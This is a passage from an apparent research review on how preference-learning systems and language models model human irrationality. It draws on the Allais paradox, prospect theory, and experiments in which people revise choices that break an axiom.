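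*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) compared a learner that knew which kind of irrationality a simulated person had with one that always assumed noisy (Boltzmann) rationality. Using the wrong model harmed learning far more than the irrationality itself did. In one example, a short-sighted person goes to a nearby reward because they do not see a better one further away. The Boltzmann learner concludes that the nearby reward must be almost as good. A learner that knows the person is short-sighted doesn't draw this conclusion, so irrational behaviour can still be informative if the learner knows what kind of irrationality it is.

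### Language models' own choices

People increasingly ask language models for advice, and these models usually have no explicit formula for human choice. Researchers have tested whether the models' own choices are consistent and whether the models predict people's choices correctly. Success on one test does not guarantee success on the other. A model could follow expected utility in its own choices and still correctly predict that its user will take 1A and 2B.

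Nobandegani and colleagues gave GPT-4 Kahneman and Tversky's version of the Allais problem. It chose the option with the higher expected winnings each time, so it did not show the Allais pattern. On Ellsberg's urn it did show the human pattern, and it justified one choice by claiming that 60 winning balls gave a higher chance than an unknown number between 30 and 90. Its answers on the urn became consistent when the researchers gave it a general principle to follow. They tested one model on a few famous problems, which may have been in its training data.

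Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, tested 20 models on three less familiar pairs of gambles and found two groups. The choices of leading reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an agent that always maximises expected winnings. For leading conversational models the correlation was below 0.5, and their choices often changed with the order of the options. Neither group chose much like the 360 people who faced the same gambles. Comparisons between versions of the same open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning was the main cause of the difference between the groups.

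Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, seem to report the opposite. They found that larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one of six such questions, and Claude 3 Opus to four. However, these models are older than the reasoning models that Ge and colleagues tested. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback made the models' preferences more human-like, but they did not test this.

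Consistency on one axiom or in one kind of task may not extend to others. In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) found that ten Llama models rarely violated transitivity when choosing between gambles. Satisfying transitivity does not rule out the Allais pattern, however. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) studied 12 models choosing between standard and premium products. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose the premium product when the prompt described the purchase in terms of pleasure or quality instead of practical need. Larger models and step-by-step reasoning did not reliably reduce the effect.

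### What language models expect people to choose

*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) asked five models to predict people's choices in up to 9,831 gambling problems. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always choosing the option with the higher expected winnings, while people's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48. GPT-4o's answers were closer to people's actual choices when the researchers asked it to predict what monkeys would choose instead.

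In this study, "rational" means only maximising expected winnings. Someone who maximises expected utility but is cautious about money will often turn down the option with higher expected winnings, and so would count as less rational. In the Allais problem, 1A pays a certain $1 million, while 1B has expected winnings of $1.39 million. A model based on the assumption that people maximise expected winnings would predict 1B and 2B, and would be wrong about anyone who chooses 1A, whether or not their choices violate expected utility theory.

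Liu and colleagues ran their experiments on models from 2024, but later studies found similar problems. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) tested how well language models could use a person's earlier survey answers to predict their answers to new questions. DeepSeek V4-Flash's predictions reproduced 11 of 16 well-known effects in human judgement, up from 7 for two earlier DeepSeek models, but those of the recent Gemma-4-31B reproduced only 5. The models were also poor at predicting how different people's answers to the same question varied. On about half of the tasks, the correlation across people between predicted and actual answers was no better than chance. The models were much better at predicting how one person's answers varied from question to question.

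Other studies report similar results. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports that simulated consumers knew the definitions of fees far better than real consumers did, and that their opinions on fairness varied less. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* reports that ChatGPT and Claude often lost games in which players have to anticipate each other's guesses, because the models overestimated how logical people were. The language of the prompt can also affect accuracy. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025), two OpenAI models predicted people's lottery choices from details such as age and income. They were less accurate when prompted in Chinese than in English, even though Chinese was closer to the participants' everyday language.

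Liu and colleagues also tested the reverse task, inferring what someone likes from what they chose. The models ranked 47 choices between groups of sweets by how strongly each choice showed a liking for one particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with the ranking people gave in an earlier psychology experiment. People also interpret each other's choices as if they were rational, even though those choices often are not. Human feedback may therefore fail to correct a language model that assumes choices are rational, because the people judging its interpretations are likely to assume the same.

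## Inferring systematic biases together with preferences

A learner that knows what mistakes a person tends to make can often work out what they wanted. For example, if someone always underestimates how long a job will take, missing a deadline is weak evidence that they didn't care about it. Researchers have built learners that treat errors as systematic instead of random, and infer both the biases and the preferences from the same behaviour. Most of the main experiments date from 2016 to 2021 and used simulated people or small games, so they are better evidence of what is possible than of how current systems work.

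Each of these methods has to put a person's attitude to risk either in the human model, where the learner will correct it, or in the reward, where the learner will keep it. Choices between lotteries can't show which is right, so the designer usually assumes an answer, sometimes just by calling the attitude a bias or a preference. *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bergerson, 2021), a review of the field that uses the same Allais gambles as this report, lists risk aversion and ambiguity aversion among the biases.

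### False beliefs and temptation

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, inferred preferences from short walks through a grid of streets with several restaurants. Their learner takes a walker's route and computes a probability for each combination of how much the walker likes each restaurant, which ones they believe are open, how impatient they are, whether they foresee their own impatience, and how noisy their choices are. It starts by treating all combinations as equally probable, then uses Bayes' rule to shift probability toward those that make the observed route more likely.

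The impatience takes the form of hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k measures how impatient the person is. With k at 1 and delays in days, $100 now is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. Thirty days earlier, the same two rewards were 30 and 31 days away and worth 3.23 and 3.44, so the person would have planned to wait. Evans and colleagues call a planner naive if it doesn't foresee this change of mind and sophisticated if it does.

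In one episode, Alice sets off for a vegetarian cafe by the shortest route, comes to a donut shop on the way and goes in. This is a poor route for someone who wanted donuts all along, because another donut shop was closer. The learner infers that Alice is either very erratic or naive. If she is naive, she must prefer the cafe to the donuts, but not by enough to walk past them. In another episode, Beth reaches the cafe by a long detour that avoids the donut shop. She may be sophisticated, or she may have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing that it was closed.

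Evans and colleagues compared the learner's conclusions with those of human judges. In the most striking case, someone went to the donut shop twice and once took the long detour to the cafe. A learner that ignores temptation infers that this person prefers donuts. The learner that allows for temptation gave a 59% probability that they prefer the cafe, and 54% of 50 human judges agreed (reported margin ±7 points). When 71 other people explained a single episode in their own words, their three most common kinds of explanation matched the learner's top three.

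This is evidence that the learner interprets behaviour much as people do, although the 54% is too close to an even split to add much support. It doesn't show that the interpretations are correct, because the walkers are invented and have no real preferences to check them against. Evans and colleagues said that finding a better standard than human judgement was a priority.

Their learner models people as maximising expected utility with some noise, so it has no setting for attitude to risk apart from the utilities themselves. It could explain a person's choice of 1A and 2B only by noise or by a false belief. If u($5m) is 2, for example, choosing 1A makes sense for someone who thinks 1B has more than a 10% chance of paying nothing and a correspondingly smaller chance of paying $1 million. The learner would then correct the belief and recommend 1B.

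### Altering one part of a rational planner

The simulated people in *Human irrationality* all come from changes to the Bellman equation, which describes how an ideal planner values a situation s:

V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

For each action a, the planner considers every situation s′ that could come next. It multiplies the value of s′ by a discount factor γ, because that value lies in the future, and adds the immediate reward r. It then weights each total by the probability P of reaching s′ and adds up the results. V(s) is the sum for the best action. Changing any part of the equation gives a different kind of bias.

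| Part of the equation | Change | Resulting behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the best action | Better actions are only more likely | Noisy-rational choice |
| Probabilities | Raise each to a power n, then rescale them to add up to 1 | Overestimates control if n is above 1, treats outcomes as more equally likely if n is below 1 |
| Probabilities | Shift them towards good or bad outcomes | Optimism or pessimism |
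| Rewards | Compress large rewards and scale losses up or down | "Prospect bias" |
| Adding rewards over time | Put the largest reward in place of the sum | Cares only about the peak |
| Discounting | Plan fewer steps ahead, or discount more steeply | Short-sightedness |

The learner receives a simulated person's actions, knows which bias produced them, and returns a probability for each possible reward function. Its score depends on the probability it gives to the true function. The main test used 20 randomly generated environments with 64 possible reward functions. With enough data, the learner did better with a biased person than with a perfectly rational one for at least one setting of every bias except prospect bias.

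Biased people can reveal more about their preferences than rational people, who often make the same choice however much they want something. An expected utility maximiser who never errs always takes 1A if u($5m) is below 1.1, so the learner can't tell whether it is 1.01 or 1.09. If a noisy maximiser takes 1A 62% of the time, a learner that knows β is 100 can infer that u($5m) is 1.05. Short-sightedness can help in the same way. In a driving simulation, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into the same gap however much they valued speed, so the learner found out almost nothing about which of four reward functions they had. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead swung out to overtake if they valued speed highly, and watching them removed about half of the learner's uncertainty.

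A learner that wrongly assumed noisy rationality lost this benefit, and sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour. But a learner that knew the kind of bias and misjudged its strength often still did much better than one that assumed noise. The researchers used simulations because they couldn't directly observe a real person's reward function to check the learner's answer. They would have to infer it from what the person says or does, using the same assumptions about bias that they wanted to test.

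Prospect bias shows how easily an attitude to risk can be treated as an error. It replaces a gain of size r with log(1 + r), so the person gets less and less from each extra unit. Someone with this bias still maximises expected utility, using the compressed rewards as utilities, and never shows the Allais pattern. Suppose they can have a reward of 2 for certain or an even chance of 5 or nothing. They take the 2, because log 3 is 1.10 and half of log 6 is 0.90. A learner that corrects the bias takes the gamble for them, because the average reward is 2.5, and so overrides caution that expected utility theory permits.

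Raising the probabilities to a power n can produce the Allais pattern. If n is 0.5 and u($5m) is 1.2, the person values 1B at 0.97 and so chooses 1A. They then value 2A at 0.26 and 2B at 0.30, and choose 2B. Because the designer has modelled the altered probabilities as the person's beliefs about the world, the learner replaces them with the real ones, calculates a value of 1.01 for 1B and recommends it. A designer who saw the altered weights as a reasonable form of caution would keep the same formula but have the learner recommend 1A.

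### Learning the bias from examples

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn them from data. They trained a neural network to imitate how a person plans, using 8,000 examples of simulated people's behaviour in small mazes. The system produced a learned planner and an estimate of the rewards in each maze. They scored each estimate by how much true reward a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the estimated rewards, as a percentage of the maximum possible.

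They needed extra assumptions to get around Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar mazes, and tried two ways of separating the planner from the rewards. One version was given the true rewards for 7,000 of the mazes, learned how the person plans from those, and used this to infer the rewards in the other 1,000. The other version was given no true rewards. Its network started as a nearly perfect planner and was then adjusted to fit the behaviour, on the assumption that people are close to rational. Without this starting point, its average score fell from 86% to 3%, as the impossibility result would suggest.

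Averaged over twelve kinds of simulated people, the version with known rewards scored 90%. A network that assumed noisy rationality scored 80%, and one that assumed perfect rationality scored 67%. The neural network was flexible, but it planned only approximately. When the simulated person was rational, the learned planners scored a little under 90%, while an exact planner scored 98%. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, learners would need to combine data with what is already known about human biases.

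Their abstract gives risk aversion as an example of a bias, but none of the simulated people was risk-averse as such. Some were overcautious because they overestimated the chance of slipping into danger. On the Allais problem, the result from either version would depend on the designer's view of risk. If the network starts as a planner that maximises expected utility, it will tend to explain 1A and 2B as a departure from good planning. If it trains on known rewards, and those rewards are the dollar values of the outcomes, it will count all of a person's caution about money as bias.

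More recent work uses both approaches. The 2025 system by Schwarzer and colleagues also trains on tasks with known rewards, while Xing's 2026 model specifies in advance one kind of error, unequal attention.

### Prospect theory as a way to predict people

Prospect theory is Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people actually choose under risk. It treats outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, gives losses more weight than gains of the same size, and applies probability weighting. Bergerson wrote in 2021 that neither prospect theory nor its relatives had become a main model of human choice in inverse reinforcement learning. Some roboticists were already using it, but to predict behavior, because a robot that works near people has to predict what they will do whether or not their choices are sensible.

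Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, gave a robot the rewards and probabilities of each option along with people's past choices, and had it predict how likely people were to take each option. They compared a noisy-rational model with one that adds two transformations from prospect theory. A gain R becomes R^α, and a probability p becomes

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

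The weights come from cumulative probabilities, so 1B's 1% chance of nothing gets a weight of 1 − w(0.99), or about 9% if γ is 0.6. The weights for a 10% and an 11% chance of winning are 18.8% and 19.7%, so the extra 1% hardly matters. This model produces 1A and 2B if the person values $5 million between about 1.05 and 1.5 times as much as $1 million. Tversky and Kahneman's median value for α was 0.88, which makes $5 million worth 4.1 times as much as $1 million and leads the model to choose 1B. To fit the Allais pattern with γ at 0.6, α would have to be below about 0.25. If the weights were then removed, the model's choices would depend on whether the fitted value of $5 million was more or less than 1.1 times that of $1 million.

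In an online study, Kwon and colleagues asked 30 people whether they would stop at a yellow light or speed up. Running a red light would mean a $500 ticket, and stopping would mean a fine for returning a rental car late. Most people chose to stop, even when the light had only a 5% chance of turning red and the researchers considered stopping the worse choice. The prospect-theory model fitted people's choices better in the 5% case, but the two models did about equally well when the light was 95% likely to turn red.

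Another study involved stacking cups with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points for certain, while an unstable one earned 105 points if it stood but collapsed 80% of the time. Most of the 50 people asked online preferred the stable tower. The researchers fitted both models to these choices and scored them on the same choices, which favoured the model with more parameters. In a better test, ten people worked with the arm in person and built the stable tower in 75% of trials. With the noisy-rational model, the arm predicted that they would build the unstable tower and often reached for the cup they wanted. With the prospect-theory model, people finished faster and the arm travelled less far.

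Kwon and colleagues call the stable tower suboptimal, but its expected score is 20 points, against 21 for the unstable tower. Anyone slightly cautious about points would choose the stable tower, as most people did, without violating any axiom of expected utility. The label has some basis in the lab, where the researchers encouraged people to maximise their total points, but it wouldn't apply to people who were free to decide how much risk to take.

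The label did no harm because the robot used the human model only to plan its own movements while helping people build the tower they had chosen. An adviser with the same model might "correct" people towards the unstable tower, for an average gain of one point. A model could also predict someone's choices accurately without identifying what they value or what is good for them, as in Evans and colleagues' example of a person who smokes every day but wishes to quit.

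### Prospect theory in language model training

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, use part of prospect theory to train language models. Their method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, uses responses that people have marked as desirable or undesirable and adjusts the model to produce more of the desirable kind. Earlier methods such as Direct Preference Optimization instead need pairs of responses in which a person has picked the better one.

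The training maximises a value for each response. For a desirable response this is

v = λ × σ(β(r − z₀)),

and for an undesirable one the order of r and z₀ is reversed. Here r is the logarithm of how many times more probable the response has become since training began, and z₀ is a reference point that reflects how far the model has changed overall. The function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, so very large gains or losses add little. In this formula β controls how quickly the curve flattens, which the paper describes as risk aversion, and λ sets the weight of desirable or undesirable responses. The gains and losses are therefore changes in the model's own probabilities, and not anything that a user wins or loses.

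Ethayarajh and colleagues, mainly using GPT-4 to judge the responses, found that their method matched or beat Direct Preference Optimization for models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. In one comparison, their method raised a model's score on a set of maths problems from 40% to 53.5%. When they replaced the S-curve with a straight line, which they call risk-neutral, the score on a benchmark of difficult tasks fell from 52.6% to 6.1%.

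This does not show that the people who gave the feedback were averse to risk. The S-curve also limits the influence of examples far from the reference point, which may be mislabelled, and the straight line does not. Ethayarajh and colleagues list resistance to noisy labels as one explanation for their results. They also say that people almost certainly judge text differently from how they value monetary gambles.

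In this method, the system keeps the attitude to risk because it is part of the objective, but the developer sets it rather than learning it from a person. Tversky and Kahneman's median subject gave losses 2.25 times the weight of gains. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that training usually worked best when desirable responses had between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of undesirable ones, which means weighting losses the same as gains or less. They suggest weighting undesirable responses more when avoiding harm matters most, as in preventing toxic language.

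They also left out probability weighting, because people who judge a response never see the probabilities of all the responses the model could have given. Without probability weighting, the formula cannot represent the Allais pattern. Whether the trained model would advise a user to take 2A or 2B depends on which answers people marked as desirable, and cannot be inferred from the method's name. Developers still use the method for other reasons. *MR-Align* (2025), which trains reasoning models to be more factual, uses it and cites its ability to handle unequal numbers of good and bad examples.

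### Deriving errors from limited computation

A list of known biases may leave out important ones, while a system that learns biases without constraints may mistake people's preferences for errors, or the reverse. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise both objections and recommend resource-rational models instead. These models assume that people make good use of limited time, memory and attention, and derive the errors that would follow. Someone who acts out of habit, for example, may be saving the effort of making a new plan. Such a model can infer a person's goals from their behaviour and an assumption about how much effort thinking takes, even when the person's plan failed.

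Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue for this approach by reviewing other researchers' work, and do not test it on choices between lotteries. They suggest that it may ease the problem raised by the impossibility result. This is plausible for the most absurd explanations, such as that a person reliably does the opposite of what they want. Such a person would spend as much thought as someone who chose correctly, so saving effort cannot explain their behaviour.

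The approach is less decisive for the Allais pattern, because different shortcuts lead to opposite corrections. If the user treated 10% and 11% as equal to save effort, as on the rounding reading, they should switch from 2B to 2A. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also cite work explaining that extreme events come to mind too easily because people consider only a few possible outcomes. A user who did this might give too much weight to winning nothing in 1B, in which case they should switch from 1A to 1B.

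If the user is rounding, choosing 2B loses them 0.005, or half of one percent of the value of $1 million. Avoiding that loss is not worth any effort when the money is imaginary, but with a real million it would justify several minutes of thought. Errors that come from saving effort should therefore become rarer as real stakes rise. In the experiments with real money, however, the Allais pattern was more common at larger payoffs, so saving effort is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

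Most resource-rational models still represent what people want with a utility or reward function and add a penalty for thinking. If a researcher derives probability weighting from limited computation, the weighting is therefore modeled as part of how people choose rather than what they want, and a learner will correct it. But explaining how a habit arose does not show that the person would give it up. Someone might adopt a cautious rule because they cannot calculate every risk, and still keep it after seeing the calculation.

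Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would give more weight to decisions that people make after longer thought, and they associate preferences with how we would act if we were more reflective and better informed. If the user chose 1A and 2B in a few seconds, limited thinking is a plausible explanation. It becomes less plausible if they make the same choices after working through the numbers at length, and the learner then has more reason to treat the pattern as part of the reward.

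## What people do when shown that their choices break an axiom

A preference learner's target could be the choices a person would make after seeing that their first choices conflict, rather than the first choices themselves. Researchers study this with reflection experiments, in which people see that their choices break an axiom, or read arguments about it, and may then revise them. A learner could correct a user's choices with some confidence if nearly everyone did what Savage did and gave up 2B, but it should leave them alone if nearly everyone kept 1A and 2B.

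An AI system that learns preferences needs to find out which choices its user would stand by, and it helps to know which choices other people stood by when shown that they broke an axiom. Such findings can't settle what is rational, which Allais and Savage disagreed about, but the system's task is narrower than that.

### Endorsing a rule and then breaking it

*When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) reports an experiment with 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. It counts choices that break an axiom as mistakes if the person would not keep them after understanding both the axiom and their own choices.

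In the first stage, participants looked at 18 rules and decided whether to let the experimenters apply each one for them or to make the choices themselves. Under transitivity, for example, someone who picked A over B and B over C would automatically get A in a choice between A and C. Coloured circles stood for the lotteries, so participants knew only that the prizes would be between $0 and $30. In the second stage, they made 33 choices between lotteries. The researchers had picked these choices because people often break the axioms on them. In the third stage, participants saw each conflict between a rule they had selected and their choices. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

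At the end, the researchers randomly picked one decision and paid out the resulting lottery. If they picked a rule that a participant had selected, the participant got the lottery the rule prescribed, even if they would have preferred another. Selecting a rule therefore made sense only for people who wanted to follow it nearly always, or who found choosing tiresome.

People in experiments sometimes do what they think the researcher wants (a demand effect). To measure this, Nielsen and Rehbeck included six control axioms, each reversing a real axiom and meant to be unappealing. The control for transitivity gives C to someone who picked A over B and B over C. The control for independence reverses a preference whenever both options are mixed with a third lottery. Six meaningless rules helped hide the connection between the axioms and their controls. Anyone who agreed with every official-looking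 rule would have selected the controls too, but participants selected the real axioms about 85% of the time and the controls about 10%. For independence, the figures were 83% and 14%.

Wanting to follow an axiom did not help people follow it. The violation rate was 30% for axioms they had selected and 24% for those they had not, a difference small enough to be chance. Three quarters of the people who selected independence broke it at least once.

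### How people resolved the conflicts

The table gives the share of violations that ended in each way, in the laboratory and in a later online study. One person could contribute several violations, so these are not shares of people. In the remaining few per cent, someone either dropped the rule and also changed their choices, or changed their choices and still broke the rule.

| Rule | Violations | Changed the lottery choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
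|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six axioms | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| Branch independence | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Independence reversed (control) | 29 | 24% | 28% | 38% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Independence reversed, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% |

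Across all six axioms combined, the most common reaction was Savage's, which was to keep the axiom and change the choices that broke it. When people resolved a conflict by changing either their lottery choices or their acceptance of the axiom, they changed the lottery choices nearly four times in five. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that violations of the standard axioms can be mistakes by people's own standards, but they don't claim that violations in general are mistakes.

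The 47% total combines results for very different axioms. The irrelevant alternatives axiom says that someone who picks A from A, B and C should still pick A when C is not on offer. People who broke it usually corrected themselves, but when they broke the independence axiom, they most often left the conflict unresolved. The total is therefore a poor measure of how people feel about the Allais pattern, because much of it comes from axioms that have nothing to do with that pattern.

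Strictly, the Allais problem falls under what Nielsen and Rehbeck call branch independence. Independence compares two lotteries before and after mixing, while branch independence compares two mixed pairs and requires that replacing the part they share, here the 89%, not reverse the preference. People changed their lottery choices in 12 of the 22 violations and dropped the axiom in none, which gives some support to Savage's view. But these figures come from a single question, and there are only eight violations of the matching control to compare them with.

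The online study had far more data on independence. Nielsen and Rehbeck recruited 500 people, of whom 75% selected independence and 25% selected its control, which requires a reversal wherever independence forbids one. People changed their lottery choices to fit the rule they had selected in 31% of violations, whether that rule was independence or the control. A pair of choices that breaks the control satisfies independence, so in about 67 cases people saw the conflict and switched from choices consistent with expected utility to choices that violate it.

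The online participants also answered ten puzzles from the cognitive reflection test and similar sets, where the answer that first comes to mind is usually wrong. Among those who scored below average, 36% changed their lottery choices to fit the independence axiom and 17% dropped it. Among those who scored above average, 27% changed their choices and 30% dropped the axiom. This is only a correlation, but it is some evidence against a designer's expectation that more reflective people will agree with Savage.

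### A reanalysis and a partial replication

The pooled result is widely cited. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, examined 86 papers that cite Nielsen and Rehbeck and found that 55 use the study as evidence that violations are mistakes or that people are willing to correct them. They then reanalysed the original data one axiom at a time. For each axiom, they gave equal weight to everyone who had broken it, however often, and allowed for similarity between the same person's answers.

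Bayle and colleagues tested whether people changed their lottery choices more often to fit an axiom than to fit its control. People did so for irrelevant alternatives and transitivity. The researchers found no reliable difference for independence, either in the laboratory or online, and none for dominance, branch independence or consistency, the rule that someone who picks A over B should do so again when offered the same choice.

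The null result for consistency is much weaker evidence than the online null result for independence. People corrected 79% of their violations of consistency, but the control for consistency produced only seven violations, so the comparison could miss even a large difference. The online result for independence compares 471 violations with 216, and the two sets of outcomes are almost identical.

In March 2025 Bayle and colleagues collected new data from 451 Americans online. They tested only the irrelevant-alternatives axiom, so the new data are not direct evidence about the Allais pattern. The effect appeared again but was smaller. On average, people who had selected and broken the axiom corrected 21% of their violations, compared with 7% for the control. In the original laboratory data, the averages were 71% and 17%. The control was selected by 51% of the new participants, compared with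 12% in the laboratory. It was a rule designed to be unattractive, so many of the new participants who selected it probably misunderstood it or agreed without much thought.

Bayle and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference between axioms. One is that people who break independence reject it as a norm. The other is that independence, like dominance and branch independence, involves mixtures of lotteries, which are hard to think about, so people may not see that they have broken a rule they accept. Which explanation is right matters for a learner, because only the first counts against correcting the user. The comparison with the control axiom can't show which is right, because both explanations predict that people will correct few of their violations.

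### Arguments for Savage and for Allais

An older kind of experiment gives people an argument against their choices. In 1974 Slovic and Tversky asked 29 people to choose in a version of the Allais problem with imaginary prizes. Those who had broken the sure-thing principle read an argument for following it, and those who had followed it read an argument for breaking it. When everyone chose again, violations were still the most common pattern.

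The economists Humphrey and Kruse repeated this test in 2024 with 147 people and real money. They presented the lotteries as numbered tickets, much as Savage did. Tickets 26 to 100 carried the same prize whichever option a person chose. Participants then saw their two choices again beside an argument for the opposite position. The researchers described this argument as the view of some economists and told participants they did not have to follow it.

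Sixty people (41%) violated the sure-thing principle before the arguments, and 61 did afterwards. The total barely changed because the arguments changed people's choices in both directions. Of the 60 who started with a violation, 32 switched to consistent choices, while 33 of the 87 who started out consistent switched to a violation, 31 of them to the Allais pattern.

The mix of violations changed more than the total number. The Allais pattern and the opposite violation were about equally common at first, but after the arguments, 50 people showed the Allais pattern and 11 made the opposite violation. Humphrey and Kruse point out that they gave nobody an argument for the opposite violation and know of none. At least 59% of the people who started with the opposite violation became consistent.

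They also concluded that Allais's argument was more persuasive than Savage's, because more people moved to the Allais pattern than away from it. But the two arguments changed the minds of about the same share of the readers they could have won over. Of the 87 people who started with consistent choices, 31 (36%) moved to the Allais pattern. At most 42 people started with the Allais pattern, and 16 of them (at least 38%) moved to consistent choices.

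Some of the changes must also be noise. If everyone whose choices violated the axiom had chosen again at random, half would have ended up consistent, which is close to the 53% who did. But random choice cannot explain the changes among people who started out consistent, because it would have moved as many of them to the opposite violation as to the Allais pattern. Only 2 moved to the opposite violation, while 31 moved to the Allais pattern, so something in the argument influenced them.

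People may also have switched because they wanted to please the experimenter, which is known as a demand effect. Humphrey and Kruse argue that people who only wanted to please would have followed Savage's and Allais's arguments equally often, but 53% switched after Savage's and 36% after Allais's. This shows that compliance was not the only influence, but it could still have contributed to both figures. An experiment in Kruse's doctoral thesis provides better evidence against a demand effect. Some participants read one argument, while others read both and so had no single piece of advice to comply with. Whether people switched did not depend on which treatment they were in.

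According to Bayle and colleagues, Humphrey and Kruse's 2025 follow-up study, also with a large sample, again found that people still violate the axiom after hearing the case for it. That fits their own reading of independence.

### Why the experiments seem to disagree

Nielsen and Rehbeck emphasise correction, and Humphrey and Kruse emphasise persistence. Yet the correction rate was higher in Humphrey and Kruse's experiment, where 53% of the people who began with a violation became consistent. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants changed their lottery choices in 34% of violations of independence. The first figure is a share of people and the second a share of violations, and the lotteries differed, so the gap means little. But it does not suggest that Humphrey and Kruse's participants were unusually stubborn.

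The studies differ mainly in how they treated people who started out consistent. Humphrey and Kruse gave them a reason to abandon independence, and a third did. Nielsen and Rehbeck invited them to revise only if they had selected a control axiom, which few had. In that study, someone who satisfied independence without thinking much about it never saw Allais's argument for certainty, so revisions prompted by the real axioms could almost only raise compliance. Humphrey and Kruse's procedure lets people move both ways, so it better indicates how many people would accept the axiom after hearing both sides.

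The experiments also asked people to judge different things. When a rule is drawn in coloured circles, with no million dollars at stake, it is easy to agree that mixing in a third lottery should make no difference. People see the appeal of certainty only in a case like 1A. Presenting the rule abstractly also has an advantage, because participants who later meet a conflict compare their choices with a rule they picked themselves, not with an expert's opinion. In other studies, Benjamin and colleagues showed people their conflicting choices without naming an axiom, and *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) left out the control axioms, whose presence may make real axioms look better by comparison.

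Humphrey and Kruse suggest that the difference may also arise because people correct the violations they can't justify and keep the ones they can. Their data fit this explanation, since people gave up the opposite violation more readily than the Allais pattern. It would also explain why Nielsen and Rehbeck found so many corrections for irrelevant alternatives, where violations are hard to justify. A preference learner could use this distinction, because a user who picks 1B and 2A is more likely to welcome a correction than one who picks 1A and 2B, even though both have broken independence.

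### Why people leave a conflict standing

In almost half of the violations of independence in the laboratory, people kept both the axiom and the choices that broke it. Some of them may well have been siding with Allais, who held that reasonable people can violate independence. Gilboa and colleagues argued in 2009 that someone can endorse a rule in general and still make an exception where it conflicts with a strong preference in a particular case. For example, a person might want independence to govern small gambles and still insist on taking a guaranteed million.

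Keeping a choice that breaks an axiom is weak evidence of having thought it through, because many people keep choices that break even dominance. Under dominance, people should choose one lottery over another if it gives at least as good a chance of winning more than any given amount, and a better chance for some amounts. For example, they should choose a 20% chance of $10 over a 20% chance of $7. Dominance was the most popular axiom, selected by 90% of participants, and it is hard to see why anyone who wanted more money would knowingly break it. Yet when their choices conflicted with it, people kept both the axiom and the choices in 49% of cases, slightly more than for independence, and dropped the axiom in another 21%.

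Confusion probably accounts for part of this. People were least likely to act on the three rules that involve mixing lotteries. In the online study, participants who answered more comprehension questions correctly were less likely to leave a conflict unresolved than to drop the axiom.

Others may not have cared enough to revise. With prizes of at most $30 and only one of more than 50 decisions drawn for payment, improving a lottery by 50 cents was worth less than a cent. Someone nearly indifferent between the two options had even less reason to revise, and Nielsen and Rehbeck note that their experiment cannot detect indifference. People also showed signs of fatigue. They left 31% of conflicts unrevised the first time they met one for a given axiom and 40% the last time, though the difference could be chance. In a version where making one's own choice cost $1, people selected more rules and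 so faced more conflicts, and the figure rose from 33% to 65%.

### What a learner can infer from the user's response

Suppose a learner shows its user that 1A and 2B conflict, and the user keeps both. Before asking, the learner thought it equally likely that the pattern was an error and that it was a settled attitude to risk. Violations of dominance are a reasonable stand-in for errors, and people failed to correct those 71% of the time. Even if people with a settled attitude never change their choices, the refusal raises the probability of a settled attitude only from 50% to 58%:

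0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.71) ≈ 0.58.

Dropping the axiom is also hard to interpret, although it looks like a clearer sign of what people think. Online, people who dropped the axiom took 41 seconds on average to make their first click, compared with 28 for those who changed their lottery choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck think the delay may reflect indifference or confusion. In the laboratory, people dropped dominance more often than they dropped independence.

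Now suppose the user gives up 2B. The control axioms give a rough idea of how often people make such changes for reasons unrelated to the rule's merits. In the laboratory, people changed their choices to fit independence in 34% of violations and to fit its reversal, a control axiom, in 24%, so perhaps two thirds of the corrections would have happened with any rule. The same comparison online suggests that all of them would have. These estimates are probably too high, because people who select a control axiom tend to have understood less and may be easier to sway. The comparison is still a reason not to treat one revision as the user's considered view, especially when the learner has just told the user that something is wrong.

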